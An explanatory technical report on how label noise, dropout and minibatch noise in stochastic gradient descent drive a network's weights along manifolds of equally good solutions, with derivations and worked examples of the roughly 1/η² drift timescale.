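# How long noise-driven drift takes compared with real neural network training runs

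## Solutions that fit the training data equally well

Noise-driven drift is a slow movement of a neural network's weights among settings that all fit the training data equally well. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training changes them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, so matching every example exactly determines only some combinations of the weights. Random noise in the training procedure can keep changing the other combinations after the match is complete. Theory describes where this drift leads if training goes on long enough, but real training runs stop after a limited number of steps.

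### How training works

The training loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers (the labels) on the training examples. In the simplest case, it is the average squared error. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small step against it. The learning rate, η, multiplies the gradient at each step.

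An exact gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset, so practitioners estimate it at each step from a small random sample, a minibatch. The resulting method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇ℓₖ(θₖ)

Here θₖ denotes all the weights at step k, and ℓₖ is the loss on the minibatch drawn at that step. The minibatch gradient equals the gradient over the full training set on average but differs from it at almost every step, and this error is called minibatch noise. Some researchers also add label noise, a fresh random error in the training labels at every step. Much of the theory concerns label noise because it makes the mathematics much simpler.

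A computer generates its random choices from a starting number, the seed. In a training run, the seed fixes the initial weights and the order in which the examples appear. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds start from different weights and follow different paths.

The learning rate usually changes during a run, following a schedule. Language models are typically trained with a cosine schedule, in which the rate starts high and falls along a cosine curve over a preset number of steps. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied an alternative that holds the rate constant for most of the run, then cuts it quickly over roughly the last tenth of the steps.

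### The minimizer manifold

Suppose a network has D weights and must fit n examples, each with a single number as its label. Fitting one example exactly puts one equation on the weights. Each equation normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions, as when one equation in three unknowns leaves a two-dimensional surface. Fitting all n examples therefore leaves a surface of dimension D−n.

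In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proved a formal version of this counting argument. If D exceeds n and the network's output varies smoothly with its weights, the settings with zero squared error form a smooth surface of dimension D−n, though the data may first need an arbitrarily small change. The surface can be empty, because a badly chosen network may be unable to fit the data. For one family of networks, Cooper also proved that solutions exist when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples.

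Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, get the same dimension by requiring the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the D weights, to have rank n everywhere on the surface. This means that no example's row is a weighted sum of the other rows. A duplicated example would break the condition because its equation repeats an existing one and so removes no dimension.

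When each label has several components, each component adds an equation. Training on 50,000 images in ten classes gives 500,000 equations, so a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights would keep more than ten million free dimensions. This count is idealized because many networks use activation functions with a kink, which violates the smoothness assumption, and because the usual classification loss approaches zero without ever reaching it.

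A minimizer manifold is a connected surface of weight settings that all reach the same lowest training loss. "Connected" means that a path along the surface joins any two of its points. The dimension count does not guarantee that all solutions lie on one such surface, and Li, Wang and Arora allow for several separate pieces. Extra weights help to join these pieces. A network of the smallest size that can fit the data may have isolated solutions, and *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that adding one neuron per layer is enough to connect them into a single zero-loss manifold.

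A simple example is a network with two weights that multiplies its input by u and then by v, trained only on the input 1 with the label 1. The loss is ½(uv−1)², which is zero wherever uv = 1. The number of weights minus the number of examples is one, which matches the dimension of this set of solutions, a hyperbola. One branch of the hyperbola has both weights positive, and the other has both negative. Any path between the branches must pass through a point where one weight is zero, and the loss there is ½.

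When the learning rate η is small, noise rarely carries the weights across a barrier between separate pieces of the surface. Li, Wang and Arora cite a result that, under general conditions, a jump between basins takes a number of steps exponential in 1/η. Drift at small learning rates therefore stays on the piece the run reached.

### Sharpness

All points on a minimizer manifold have the same loss, but the loss rises faster around some than around others. The manifold is like the level floor of a valley whose walls are close together in some stretches and far apart in others.

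The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how steeply the walls curve. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Cooper showed that at a typical zero-loss solution, n eigenvalues are positive and the other D−n are zero. The positive eigenvalues correspond to directions up the walls, and the zeros to directions along the floor, where the loss doesn't change. This report measures sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, so a flat solution is one with a small trace.

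In the two-weight network, the trace at a solution is u² + v². It is 2 at u = v = 1, the flattest point on the positive branch, and just over 16 at u = 4, v = ¼. Both solutions multiply the input by 1, so they compute the same function, but the second is about eight times as sharp.

That fact is central to a long dispute about generalization, meaning how well a trained network does on new data. The idea that flat solutions generalize better goes back to the 1990s. One argument for it is that a flat solution tolerates small errors in its weights, so the weights can be stored with fewer digits, and a shorter description suggests a simpler function. Experiments have often found that flatness correlates with better generalization. But Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a solution's weights can make it arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes (recounted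 in Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*).

Measures unaffected by such rescaling answer the objection, but they have not settled whether flatter solutions generalize better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, computed one for 56 image models trained from scratch on the large ImageNet dataset and found a correlation with test error that was close to zero or negative. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared ordinary training with common techniques for improving generalization, including one designed to seek flat solutions, and found that the techniques often led to sharper solutions that also did better on test data. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), however, introduces a new measure and reports a strong correlation. A flatter solution is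 therefore not necessarily a better one. The question of drift time remains regardless, because it concerns how far the weights move along the manifold, not how well the solutions they move toward generalize.

### A fast approach and a slow drift

SGD with a small learning rate has two phases, an approach and a drift. During the approach, the weights move down the valley wall much as they would under noise-free gradient descent. Arrival is the step at which they first get close to the minimizer manifold. During the drift, noise repeatedly pushes the weights a short way up the walls and the gradient pulls them back. These movements nearly cancel, but because the steepness of the walls changes along the valley, they leave a tiny net push along the floor.

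*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) gives an example with two weights in which the zero-loss solutions form an ellipse. The label has a random error of plus or minus 0.5 at each step. SGD first falls onto the ellipse and then moves along it to one of the two tips, where the loss surface is flattest. The tips are equally flat, so two runs that land on opposite halves of the ellipse can complete the drift and still finish far apart.

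The approach takes on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate. The drift time, which is the number of steps the drift needs to move the weights by an amount that does not shrink with η, is on the order of 1/η². Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore makes the approach about ten times longer and the drift about a hundred times longer. At η = 0.001 the two scales are a thousand steps and a million steps, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the network, the data and the noise. The theorem of Li, Wang and Arora describes the limit in which η shrinks to zero and does not give that constant for any particular network, so one has to estimate the drift time case by case.

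In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recover a hidden 100 × 100 matrix of low rank (in effect, a matrix with a simple structure) from 2,500 measurements. The training error fell quickly to zero with and without label noise. The test error levelled off at a high value without label noise, but with it the test error also fell to zero, long after the training error had stopped improving, on a timescale proportional to 1/η².

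The picture of a level floor does not suit every kind of training. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the loss in language-model pretraining resembles a river valley, whose floor slopes downhill. In such a valley, the ordinary gradient moves the weights along the floor and the training loss keeps falling. Noise-driven drift, the movement that remains where the slope is zero, would at most add to this stronger motion, and the theorems about level floors do not directly apply.

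### Why the place on the manifold matters

In the two-weight network, every point on the manifold computes the same function, so drift along it doesn't change the network's predictions. Drift matters more in larger networks, where solutions that agree on all the training data can disagree on other inputs. Blanc and colleagues trained small networks on 12 points in the plane from five random initializations. All five networks fitted the points exactly, but their curves varied widely between the points. With label noise, all ten random initializations led to simple curves that were straight wherever the data allowed.

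Solutions that fit the training data equally well can even follow different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. A model could accept any string with as many opening as closing brackets, or it could check that the brackets nest properly. Both rules fitted the training data equally well because every training string satisfied both or neither. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

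Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 15 copies of each configuration, combining five seeds for the initial weights with three for the order of the data. They then tested the models on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one. One group of models accepted nearly all of these strings, another rejected most, and a third, smaller group decided by the first symbol. Models with two or three layers could end up in either of the two main groups, depending on the settings and the seed.

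This experiment shows that models can fit the training data almost perfectly and still learn different rules. It does not show that drift determines which rule a model learns. The paper attributes the difference to depth, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) and seed, and the models may have been committed to a rule well before they reached the manifold. Drift could affect the choice only if both rules lay on the same connected piece of the manifold and the weights had time to travel from one to the other.

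A training run has a limited number of steps and uses some of them to reach a solution that fits the training data. Drift among such solutions has only the remaining steps, and its speed scales with the square of the learning rate, which the schedule is usually lowering by then. If training stops before the drift finishes, the network keeps a solution near the first one it reached, which depends on the random seed.

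## How gradient noise causes a drift, and why it takes about 1/η² steps

The minimizer manifold is like the floor of a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Label noise keeps the weights slightly off this floor, which makes them drift in a particular direction. This happens even though the gradient of the training loss is zero on the manifold and the error that label noise adds to it is zero on average.

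Blanc and colleagues discovered this effect for label noise, and Li, Wang and Arora later developed a general theory of it. The mechanism appears even in a valley with only two directions, one along the floor and one across it.

### Shaking across the valley

Let s be the position along the floor and z the distance from it. Close to the floor the loss is approximately

L(s, z) = ½ κ(s) z²

where κ(s) is the curvature of the walls at position s. The loss is zero wherever z = 0, so that line is the minimizer manifold. The loss doesn't curve along the line, so the sharpness at position s is simply κ(s).

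The slope across the valley is κz. One step of SGD therefore changes z to

(1 − ηκ) z + η × noise

Each step removes a fraction ηκ of the displacement z and adds a fresh random kick. This is a discrete-time version of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which random noise competes with a pull toward the centre that is proportional to the distance from it. Any initial displacement dies away in about 1/(ηκ) steps. After that, the kicks and the pull balance, and z fluctuates around zero with a steady spread.

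To find that spread, write N for the variance of the noise and V for the variance of z. In balance, a step must leave V unchanged:

V = (1 − ηκ)² V + η² N

The solution is V = ηN / (κ(2 − ηκ)). When ηκ is small, this is about ηN/(2κ), so the variance is proportional to η and the typical distance from the floor is proportional to √η. Lowering the learning rate brings the weights closer to the floor, but they don't settle on it while the noise persists.

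Label noise simplifies the calculation in two ways. First, an error ξ in a label changes the gradient by −ξ∇f, where f is the network's output on that example. Moving along the valley floor doesn't change the outputs on the training examples, so ∇f has no component in that direction, and label noise at an exact fit kicks the weights only across the valley. Second, where the output is more sensitive to the weights, the variance N of the kicks and the curvature κ of the walls increase in the same proportion, so N = cκ, where c is a constant that depends only on the noise. If the label error is +δ or −δ at random and each step uses one example, c = δ². With minibatches of B examples, each with its own error, c = δ²/B.

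Putting N = cκ into the formula for V cancels the curvature and leaves V ≈ ηc/2. Steep directions have stronger noise but also a stronger pull back toward the minimum, so the weights eventually spread equally far in steep and gentle directions, though the spread takes longer to settle in gentle ones. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) showed that directions where the curvature is too small for the spread to reach its balanced value add little to the error in their analysis.

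### The push along the floor

The slope of the loss along the floor is the derivative of ½κ(s)z² with respect to s, which is ½κ′(s)z². This slope is zero on the floor itself, where z = 0. Off the floor it depends on z², so kicks to the left and right produce a push in the same direction along the floor. Noise with no average direction therefore causes a drift.

The push varies from step to step with z². But z settles in about 1/η steps, and in that time s hardly moves, so z² can be replaced with its average, ηc/2. The average change in s per step is then

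−η × ½κ′(s) × ηc/2 = −¼ η² c κ′(s)

Each step's push along the floor is of order η², with one factor of η from the length of the step and the other from the variance of z. Nothing along the floor pulls the weights back, so these pushes accumulate, and drifting a fixed distance takes about 1/η² steps. If the learning rate changes during the run, each step contributes in proportion to its own η², so the sum of the squared learning rates measures how much drift a schedule allows.

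If the curvature is the same all along the valley, κ′ in the formula is zero, and the noise shakes the weights without moving them on average. A network with a single layer of trainable ReLU weights is close to this case. (A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.) The network's output is linear in the weights except where a unit switches on or off, so the curvature is constant within each linear piece. Blanc and colleagues report that the simplifying effect of label noise is absent for such networks, both in theory and in practice, but strong when two layers are trainable.

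A real network has many directions across the valley, and each adds its own push. With label noise the pushes add up to the slope of the trace of the Hessian. Li, Wang and Arora write the result as a flow along the manifold:

dY = −¼ P ∇tr(cH) dt

Here Y is the position on the manifold, H is the Hessian, and P is the projection that keeps only the part of the gradient along the manifold. One unit of time t is 1/η² training steps. The weights move towards lower sharpness as if sharpness were the loss, and the projection keeps them on the manifold.

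The flow has no random term because label noise never kicks the weights along the floor. Other noise sources can, and their slow SDE then contains a random walk as well as a push. The random walk has the same timescale, since kicks of size η in random directions carry the weights a distance of about η√k in k steps, which reaches order one after about 1/η² steps. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) derive the same rate for ordinary minibatch training, assuming that the loss is locally quadratic and the noise is roughly proportional to curvature. As this predicts, they found that fluctuations in vision and language models stay confined in steep directions and keep growing in nearly flat ones.

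### A network with two weights

We can do the whole calculation with the two-weight network of the previous section if we change the label of its single example from 1 to 0. The loss is then ½(uv)², which is zero wherever u or v is zero. Suppose training has reached a point near v = 0 with u = 1. The floor of the valley is the u-axis, and the curvature across it is u², so the flattest point is the origin.

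At each step the label changes from 0 to a random error ξ, equal to +δ or −δ. The updates are

u ← u − ηv(uv − ξ)

v ← v − ηu(uv − ξ)

In the second line, v follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with pull strength u². By the formula above, its variance settles at about ηδ²/2 after roughly 1/(ηu²) steps.

In the first line, the term ηvξ averages to zero because v does not depend on the newest error. The remaining term, −ηuv², averages to −u × η²δ²/2, so each step multiplies u by 1 − η²δ²/2 on average. The time constant of the drift is therefore 2/(η²δ²) steps, the time u takes to fall by a factor of e, to about 37% of its starting value. The general flow gives the same answer, because the trace is u², its slope is 2u, and −¼ × δ² × 2u is −½δ²u per unit of time.

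| Learning rate η | Label error δ | Steps to settle across the valley, at u = 1 | Typical size of v | Time constant of the drift, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.022 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.007 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.07 | 20,000 |

The drift time depends only on the product ηδ, while the settling time depends on η alone. Ten times the label error exactly offsets a learning rate ten times lower, as the last row shows. The 1/η² scaling is therefore of little use for estimating the drift time without the noise level. A run of 100,000 steps lasts five time constants in the first and last rows, but a twentieth of one with η = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, where u falls only from 1 to about 0.95.

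An exact identity confirms the result without any averaging over z². Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, a study of gradient descent with steps of finite size, uses it for a closely related model, and the algebra is the same here. Each step multiplies u² − v² by

1 − η²(uv − ξ)²

Near the floor uv is small, so the error uv − ξ is about δ in size. The quantity u² − v² therefore shrinks by a fraction η²δ² per step, and u by half that fraction. The drift needs persistent noise because, without label noise and with a small learning rate, the error uv shrinks to zero, the factor in the identity goes to 1, and u stops at whatever value it has reached.

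As u shrinks in this example, the pull on v weakens, so v takes longer to settle. Settling takes as long as the drift once u² is about ηδ²/2, which for η = δ = 0.1 means u ≈ 0.022. Below that, there is no longer a fast motion to average over. The drift also heads toward the origin, the only point where the theory of smooth manifolds does not apply. The lines u = 0 and v = 0 cross there and the Hessian vanishes, so the solutions do not form a smooth surface.

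Li, Wang and Arora found the same problem in a regression model that represents each coefficient as a difference of two squares, u² − v². Every resting point of the flow lies on the boundary of the manifold, where some weights are zero and the flow is undefined. They needed a separate argument to show that the weights approach the right resting point.

### From a local result to the full 1/η² steps

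Blanc and colleagues gave the first general proof in 2020. They assumed a squared loss, a network whose output has bounded derivatives up to third order, and bounded label noise with constant variance. Under these conditions, SGD with label noise stays near a zero-error solution if and only if that solution locally minimizes, among all zero-error solutions, the average squared length of ∇f over the training examples. At a zero-error solution, and with the factor of ½ in the loss, this average is the trace of the Hessian. In the two-weight network, ∇f is (v, u) and its squared length is u² + v².

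Their informal summary describes SGD as if it minimized the loss plus this quantity, weighted by the learning rate times the standard deviation of the label noise. The later derivations and the example above use the variance instead. Estimates of drift time should also use the variance, because the two differ by a factor of ten at δ = 0.1.

In a curve-fitting experiment like the one described earlier, Blanc and colleagues also measured the length of the fitted curve over training. It settled at about 5.2 units without label noise, but with label noise it fell to about 4.3 units, long after the training loss had come close to zero.

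Their proof, however, follows the drift only for a short stretch, because it approximates the loss around one fixed reference point and the approximation becomes too inaccurate once the weights move away from that point. Li, Wang and Arora put the limit at about η^−1.6 steps, in which the weights move about η^0.4 (η² per step times η^−1.6 steps). Leaving out constants, at η = 0.01 the proof covers about 1,600 of the 10,000 steps in the full timescale, and a distance of 0.16. At η = 0.0001 it covers about 2.5 million of 100 million steps and a distance of 0.025, so it covers a smaller share of the drift as the learning rate decreases. Damian and colleagues add that the distance must also be small compared with quantities that depend on the problem's dimension and conditioning, which makes it too small to affect the model's predictions.

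Damian and colleagues extended the result by chaining many short stretches. Within each stretch, they split the weights into three parts: a smooth path, an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck fluctuation around it, and an error at least eight times smaller than the movement they want to track. The smooth path is the one that ordinary gradient descent would take on the loss plus λR, where R is a sharpness penalty. The coefficient λ equals ησ²/B, where σ is the size of the label error and B is the minibatch size. When the path has moved far enough, they choose a new reference point on it and start again.

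Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, within about η⁻¹λ^(−1−p) steps (up to logarithmic factors), the weights come close to a point where the slope of the loss plus the penalty is nearly zero. The exponent p lies between 0 and ½ and comes from an assumption that the loss is not too flat near its minimum. With the noise and minibatch size fixed, λ is proportional to η, so the number of steps grows like η^−(2+p), somewhat faster than 1/η². This is an upper bound, so the weights may get there much sooner.

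The learning rate in this theorem can be constant, as long as it stays a fixed margin below the value at which training becomes unstable. The product λ must be small, but weak noise or large minibatches can make it small without a tiny learning rate. The theorem also requires that the network's output and its first two derivatives change smoothly, and that the run begins close to an approximate minimizer. The point the run approaches may not be the flattest on the manifold, because the slope of the sharpness is also zero at local minima and saddle points. The theorem guarantees that the weights get close to such a point at some step within the stated number of steps, but does not guarantee that they stay there.

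Li, Wang and Arora analyzed the full 1/η² steps with a different method. They consider the point that gradient descent would reach from any weights near the manifold if it had no noise and infinitely small steps. Moving the weights down the wall does not change this point, so the fast motion drops out of the equations and only the slow movement along the floor remains. They then rescale time so that one unit equals 1/η² steps, and apply Katzenberger's 1991 theorem about random processes that a strong pull keeps close to a surface.

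Their result holds for any fixed time T: as η goes to zero, the distribution of the weights after T/η² steps approaches the distribution that the slow SDE gives at time T. For label noise the SDE reduces to the flow of the previous sections. It requires

- a loss with three continuous derivatives;
- a smooth manifold of minimizers on which the Hessian has the same rank everywhere, so that no direction across the valley goes flat;
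- a surrounding region from which noise-free descent always reaches the manifold;
- a slow SDE whose solution stays inside that region, or at least stays within a bounded part of the manifold up to time T with high probability.

In the regression model described earlier, the aim is to recover d coefficients, only a few of which are nonzero. Li, Wang and Arora proved that SGD with label noise can do this from almost any starting point, given a number of examples proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients times ln d. Gradient descent without noise needs a number of examples proportional to d if it starts with very large weights. So in this model, label noise can undo the effect of a bad starting point, given enough steps.

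A flow towards lower sharpness need not reach the lowest sharpness, but *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that it does for one family of two-layer networks. These networks have fixed second-layer weights and a smooth activation such as z³ + νz, with ν positive, and their inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. Far from the flattest solutions, the sharpness falls at no less than a constant rate. Close to them, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially. To get within ε of the minimum, SGD needs on the order of log(1/ε)/(η²σ²) steps, up to further logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the loss and the starting weights. This is the same scaling as in the two-weight example, 2/(η²δ²), but for networks with nonlinear units. Once the sharpness is minimized, every hidden unit receives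 the same input on any given training example, so the network uses only one feature.

### What a limit of small learning rates leaves open

A theorem about η → 0 guarantees that the prediction becomes accurate once the learning rate is small enough, but it doesn't specify how small, or how large the error is at η = 0.1 or η = 0.001. In the regression result, Li, Wang and Arora prove that a suitable threshold for η and time T exist, but they compute neither. Gatmiry and colleagues also require η to be below a threshold, which may depend on the desired accuracy, the noise and the starting weights. An engineer with a fixed learning rate and a budget of 100,000 steps could not use these theorems to find out whether the drift will finish within that budget.

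The theorem fixes T and then shrinks η, so it describes runs of T/η² steps, not training that continues indefinitely at one learning rate. Over long enough times, rare large fluctuations can carry the weights out of the bounded region where the approximation holds.

A similar gap exists for the more familiar SDE used to model SGD as a whole, including the approach to the manifold. Li, Malladi and Arora, in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, observe that the available proofs need an unrealistically small learning rate, in the worst case exponentially small in the training time. At such learning rates noise makes no difference, and SGD performs like full-batch gradient descent. Practical learning rates are evidently larger, since on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with a learning rate of 0.8 that later fell by a factor of ten, they measured a test accuracy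 of 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for full-batch gradient descent.

The approximation may still be good without a proof, and Li, Malladi and Arora devised a way to test it. Their algorithm divides the learning rate by a number l and combines two minibatches at each step to multiply the variance of the gradient noise by l. At l = 1 the algorithm is ordinary SGD, and as l grows its path provably approaches that of the SDE. In standard image-classification settings, the test accuracy stayed the same as l increased. This is encouraging for continuous-time models in general, but it is little evidence about the drift time, because two methods can agree throughout a run that is too short for the drift to get far.

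Ignashin and colleagues give an example in which the continuous-time model fails, a one-dimensional valley whose curvature varies from minibatch to minibatch with mean λ and variance Γ. In the usual SDE, the spread of the weights stays finite as long as ηΓ is less than 2λ. Under the actual SGD updates, it stays finite only if ηΓ is less than 2λ − ηλ². When ηΓ is between these two limits, the weights in the SDE keep fluctuating near the valley floor, but under SGD their variance grows exponentially. The difference comes from the term ηλ², which vanishes as η goes to zero but matters when the learning rate is close to its stability limit.

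### The correction at finite learning rates

The same kind of term changes the drift time, and for label noise one can work out by how much. The exact variance of z was ηN/(κ(2 − ηκ)), which for label noise is ηc/(2 − ηκ). Keeping the ηκ that the earlier approximation dropped gives an average push per step of

−¼ η² c κ′(s) / (1 − ηκ/2)

The largest stable learning rate for a valley with curvature κ is 2/κ, because above that each step overshoots the floor and lands farther from it than it started. ηκ/2 is therefore the learning rate as a fraction of that limit. At a tenth of the limit, the drift is about 11% faster than the simple formula gives, and at half the limit it is twice as fast. In the first row of the table, where ηκ/2 is 0.05, the time constant is about 19,000 steps instead of 20,000 while u is still close to 1.

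Damian and colleagues' penalty, R = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − ηH/2), includes the same correction. At small learning rates, R is about a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. At larger ones, it penalizes high curvatures more than proportionally. Their theorem does not extend to the stability limit, where R becomes infinite.

Hofmann's model allows a check against simulation. It has two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(xy − 1 − ξ)², where ξ is Gaussian label noise with standard deviation σ. Without the noise, this is the two-weight network with the label 1, whose flattest positive solution is the balanced point x = y = 1. The drift reduces the imbalance x² − y². For small noise and near the balanced point, Hofmann finds that the imbalance shrinks at a rate of

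a²σ²/(1 − a)

per step. The symbol a stands for the learning rate itself. The curvature at the balanced point is 2, so the largest stable learning rate happens to be 1, and a is also the fraction of that limit. In another network these are different numbers. With a curvature of 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, the a in the denominator becomes ηκ/2 = 0.5, while the a² in the numerator remains η² = 0.0001. Hofmann's formula then agrees with the general correction above.

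Hofmann simulated the model at four noise levels between 0.01 and 0.08, and the formula matched the measured rates well over the range of learning rates plotted below the limit. The formula breaks down very close to a = 1, where the rate it gives goes to infinity. The actual rate stays finite because the fluctuations are no longer small enough for the approximation behind the formula. Hofmann derives a different law for a window around a = 1 whose width is proportional to σ. At a = 1, the rate is about 0.676σ, so it is proportional to the noise level instead of its square.

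For σ = 0.01, that gives a time constant of about 150 steps, while the uncorrected rate, a²σ², would give 10,000. Hofmann proved this law for an approximation to the training process, not the process itself, but the simulations near the limit support it. The measured rate was 1.35 times the predicted rate at σ = 0.08 and 0.99 times at σ = 0.01.

So the 1/η² law holds well below the stability limit, with a modest correction to the constant, but it can greatly overestimate the drift time near the limit. The effect on a large network depends on how many of its directions are close to the limit, since each has its own factor 1/(1 − ηκ/2), where κ is the curvature in that direction. Some probably are close. Hofmann cites experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which full-batch training raised the largest curvature to about 2/η and kept it near that value. The two-weight model doesn't include this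 rise in curvature. It also leaves out a real network's many low-curvature directions, where the correction factor is close to 1 and the drift is as slow as the simple formula implies.

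## Label noise, minibatch noise and dropout act at different speeds

The drift time of about 1/η² steps applies to label noise, and other kinds of noise can move the weights along the minimizer manifold faster or not at all. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) derives the timescales for noise of variance σ². The drift takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps with label noise and about 1/(ησ²) steps with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. At η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.1, label noise needs on the order of 100,000 steps and dropout on the order of 1,000. Minibatch noise alone produces no movement on either timescale once the network fits every example.

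### Why dropout is faster

The analysis treats the loss at each step as a function L̂(w, ξ) of the weights w and a fresh random vector ξ, whose components have mean zero and variance σ². When ξ = 0, this function equals the ordinary training loss L(w). In label noise ξ shifts the labels, while dropout multiplies each unit's output by 1 plus the corresponding component of ξ.

For small σ, averaging over the noise gives

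average of L̂(w, ξ) ≈ L(w) + σ²R(w)

where R is half the sum of the second derivatives of L̂ with respect to the components of ξ, taken at ξ = 0. The first-order term drops out because ξ averages to zero, but ξ² is never negative, so the second-order term survives. On the manifold the slope of L is zero, which leaves an average push of −ησ²∇R per step. The steep walls cancel the part of this push that points off the manifold. The rest accumulates, and after about 1/(ησ²) steps it has moved the weights a distance that does not shrink with η.

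A linear model with two weights makes this concrete. Its output is u₁ + u₂ and its label is 1, so any two weights that sum to 1 fit the data. Dropout multiplies each weight's contribution by its own random factor, and the average loss becomes

½(u₁ + u₂ − 1)² + ½σ²(u₁² + u₂²)

Among the exact fits, the second term is smallest at u₁ = u₂ = ½. Each step multiplies the difference u₁ − u₂ by 1 − ησ² on average, so the time constant is 1/(ησ²) steps. Standard dropout switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the remaining units to compensate, which gives σ² = p/(1−p). With p = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the time constant is 900 steps.

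Label noise causes no drift in this model. Both weights always receive the same gradient, so their difference never changes. The loss has the same curvature everywhere, and label noise can only cause drift where the curvature varies.

The reverse happens in the two-weight network of the earlier sections, whose solutions satisfy uv = 1. Label noise moves it towards the balanced point u = v = 1. Dropout leaves it where it is, because the hidden unit contributes uv = 1 to the output at every point of the hyperbola, so R is constant. Adding dropout to a run can therefore act on different directions of the manifold and lead to a different place, rather than simply speeding up the drift that label noise would cause.

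For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of the ReLU, Shalova and colleagues proved that dropout lowers the sum, over hidden units, of each unit's average squared contribution to the output. The related DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of units. On the manifold, its R is the sum of the losses from deleting each weight on its own. The drift therefore leads towards solutions where deleting any one weight raises the loss only slightly.

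The theorem for fast noise requires both σ and η to shrink to zero, but real dropout is not that weak. In the linear model with p = 0.1, the sum u₁ + u₂ settles at about 0.95 instead of 1, so the weights are slightly off the manifold. The theorem for label noise does not need small σ.

### Why label noise loses a factor of η

With a squared loss and one example, the noisy loss is

½(f − y − ξ)² = ½(f − y)² − ξ(f − y) + ½ξ²

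where f is the network's output and y is the true label. The coefficient of ξ² is ½ whatever the weights are, so R has no slope and the average push vanishes. Shalova and colleagues use the word "degenerate" for noise of this kind. Only the middle term affects the weights. It averages to zero at every step, so it can cause a drift only through the displacement across the valley described in the previous section. The variance of that displacement is proportional to ησ², which brings in the extra factor of η.

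Larger batches slow the drift from label noise but don't weaken dropout's average push. Independent label errors partly cancel within a batch, so the drift is B times slower with batches of B examples, and N times slower if each step uses all N training examples. For dropout, R is already an average over the noise, so a larger batch brings each step closer to that average without making it smaller.

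| Noise source | Drift time, in steps | Where the drift leads |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 1/(ησ²) | Smaller squared contributions from individual units |
| Random shift of all weights before each gradient is computed | 1/(ησ²) | Lower trace of the Hessian |
| Label noise on N examples, full batch | N/(η²σ²) | Lower trace of the Hessian |
| Gaussian noise added to the gradient | 1/(η²σ²) | A random walk, with a push towards a smaller product of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues |
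| Minibatch noise, every example fitted | No movement on either scale | The weights stay where they arrived |

The second row shows that sharpness can fall quickly. When each step uses the gradient at randomly shifted weights w + ξ, R is half the trace of the Hessian. The weights then move toward the same flat solutions as with label noise, but faster by a factor of order 1/η.

Shalova and colleagues simulated a loss with two weights whose minimizers form a circle. One run used the noisy loss L + ½a(w)ξ², where a varies around the circle, and the other used L + ½|w|²ξ, which has no ξ² term. The presence of that term is what separates the fast kind of noise from the slow kind, though neither run used dropout or label noise itself. The first run moved along the circle much faster. The plot's caption gives η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, for which the timescales are 1,000 steps for the first run and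 10,000 for the second. An appendix gives η = 0.3 and σ = 0.03 for the same plot, which would make them about 3,700 and 12,300. Because of this discrepancy, the simulation is better evidence for which kind of noise is faster than for how much faster it is.

### Minibatch noise dies out once the network fits every example

Shalova and colleagues represent random minibatch sampling as a weight 1 + ξᵢ on the loss ℓᵢ of example i, where ξᵢ is −1 if the example is left out of the batch. Each example is included independently, so the batch size varies from step to step. This noisy loss is linear in ξ, which rules out a fast drift.

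Minibatch noise also fails to produce the slow drift once the model fits every example exactly. Its kicks are random combinations of the per-example gradients ∇ℓᵢ. In regression, ∇ℓᵢ is the error on example i times ∇f, and every error is zero on a manifold of exact fits. Label noise keeps working there because its kick is ξ∇f, which does not depend on the error. In the theorem's limit, the weights therefore stay where they arrive on the manifold. Shalova and colleagues connect this with work by Wojtowytsch, who found that minibatch SGD with small steps may collapse onto the manifold and stop completely. HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Shape Matters* that a run that reaches an exact fit stays there forever.

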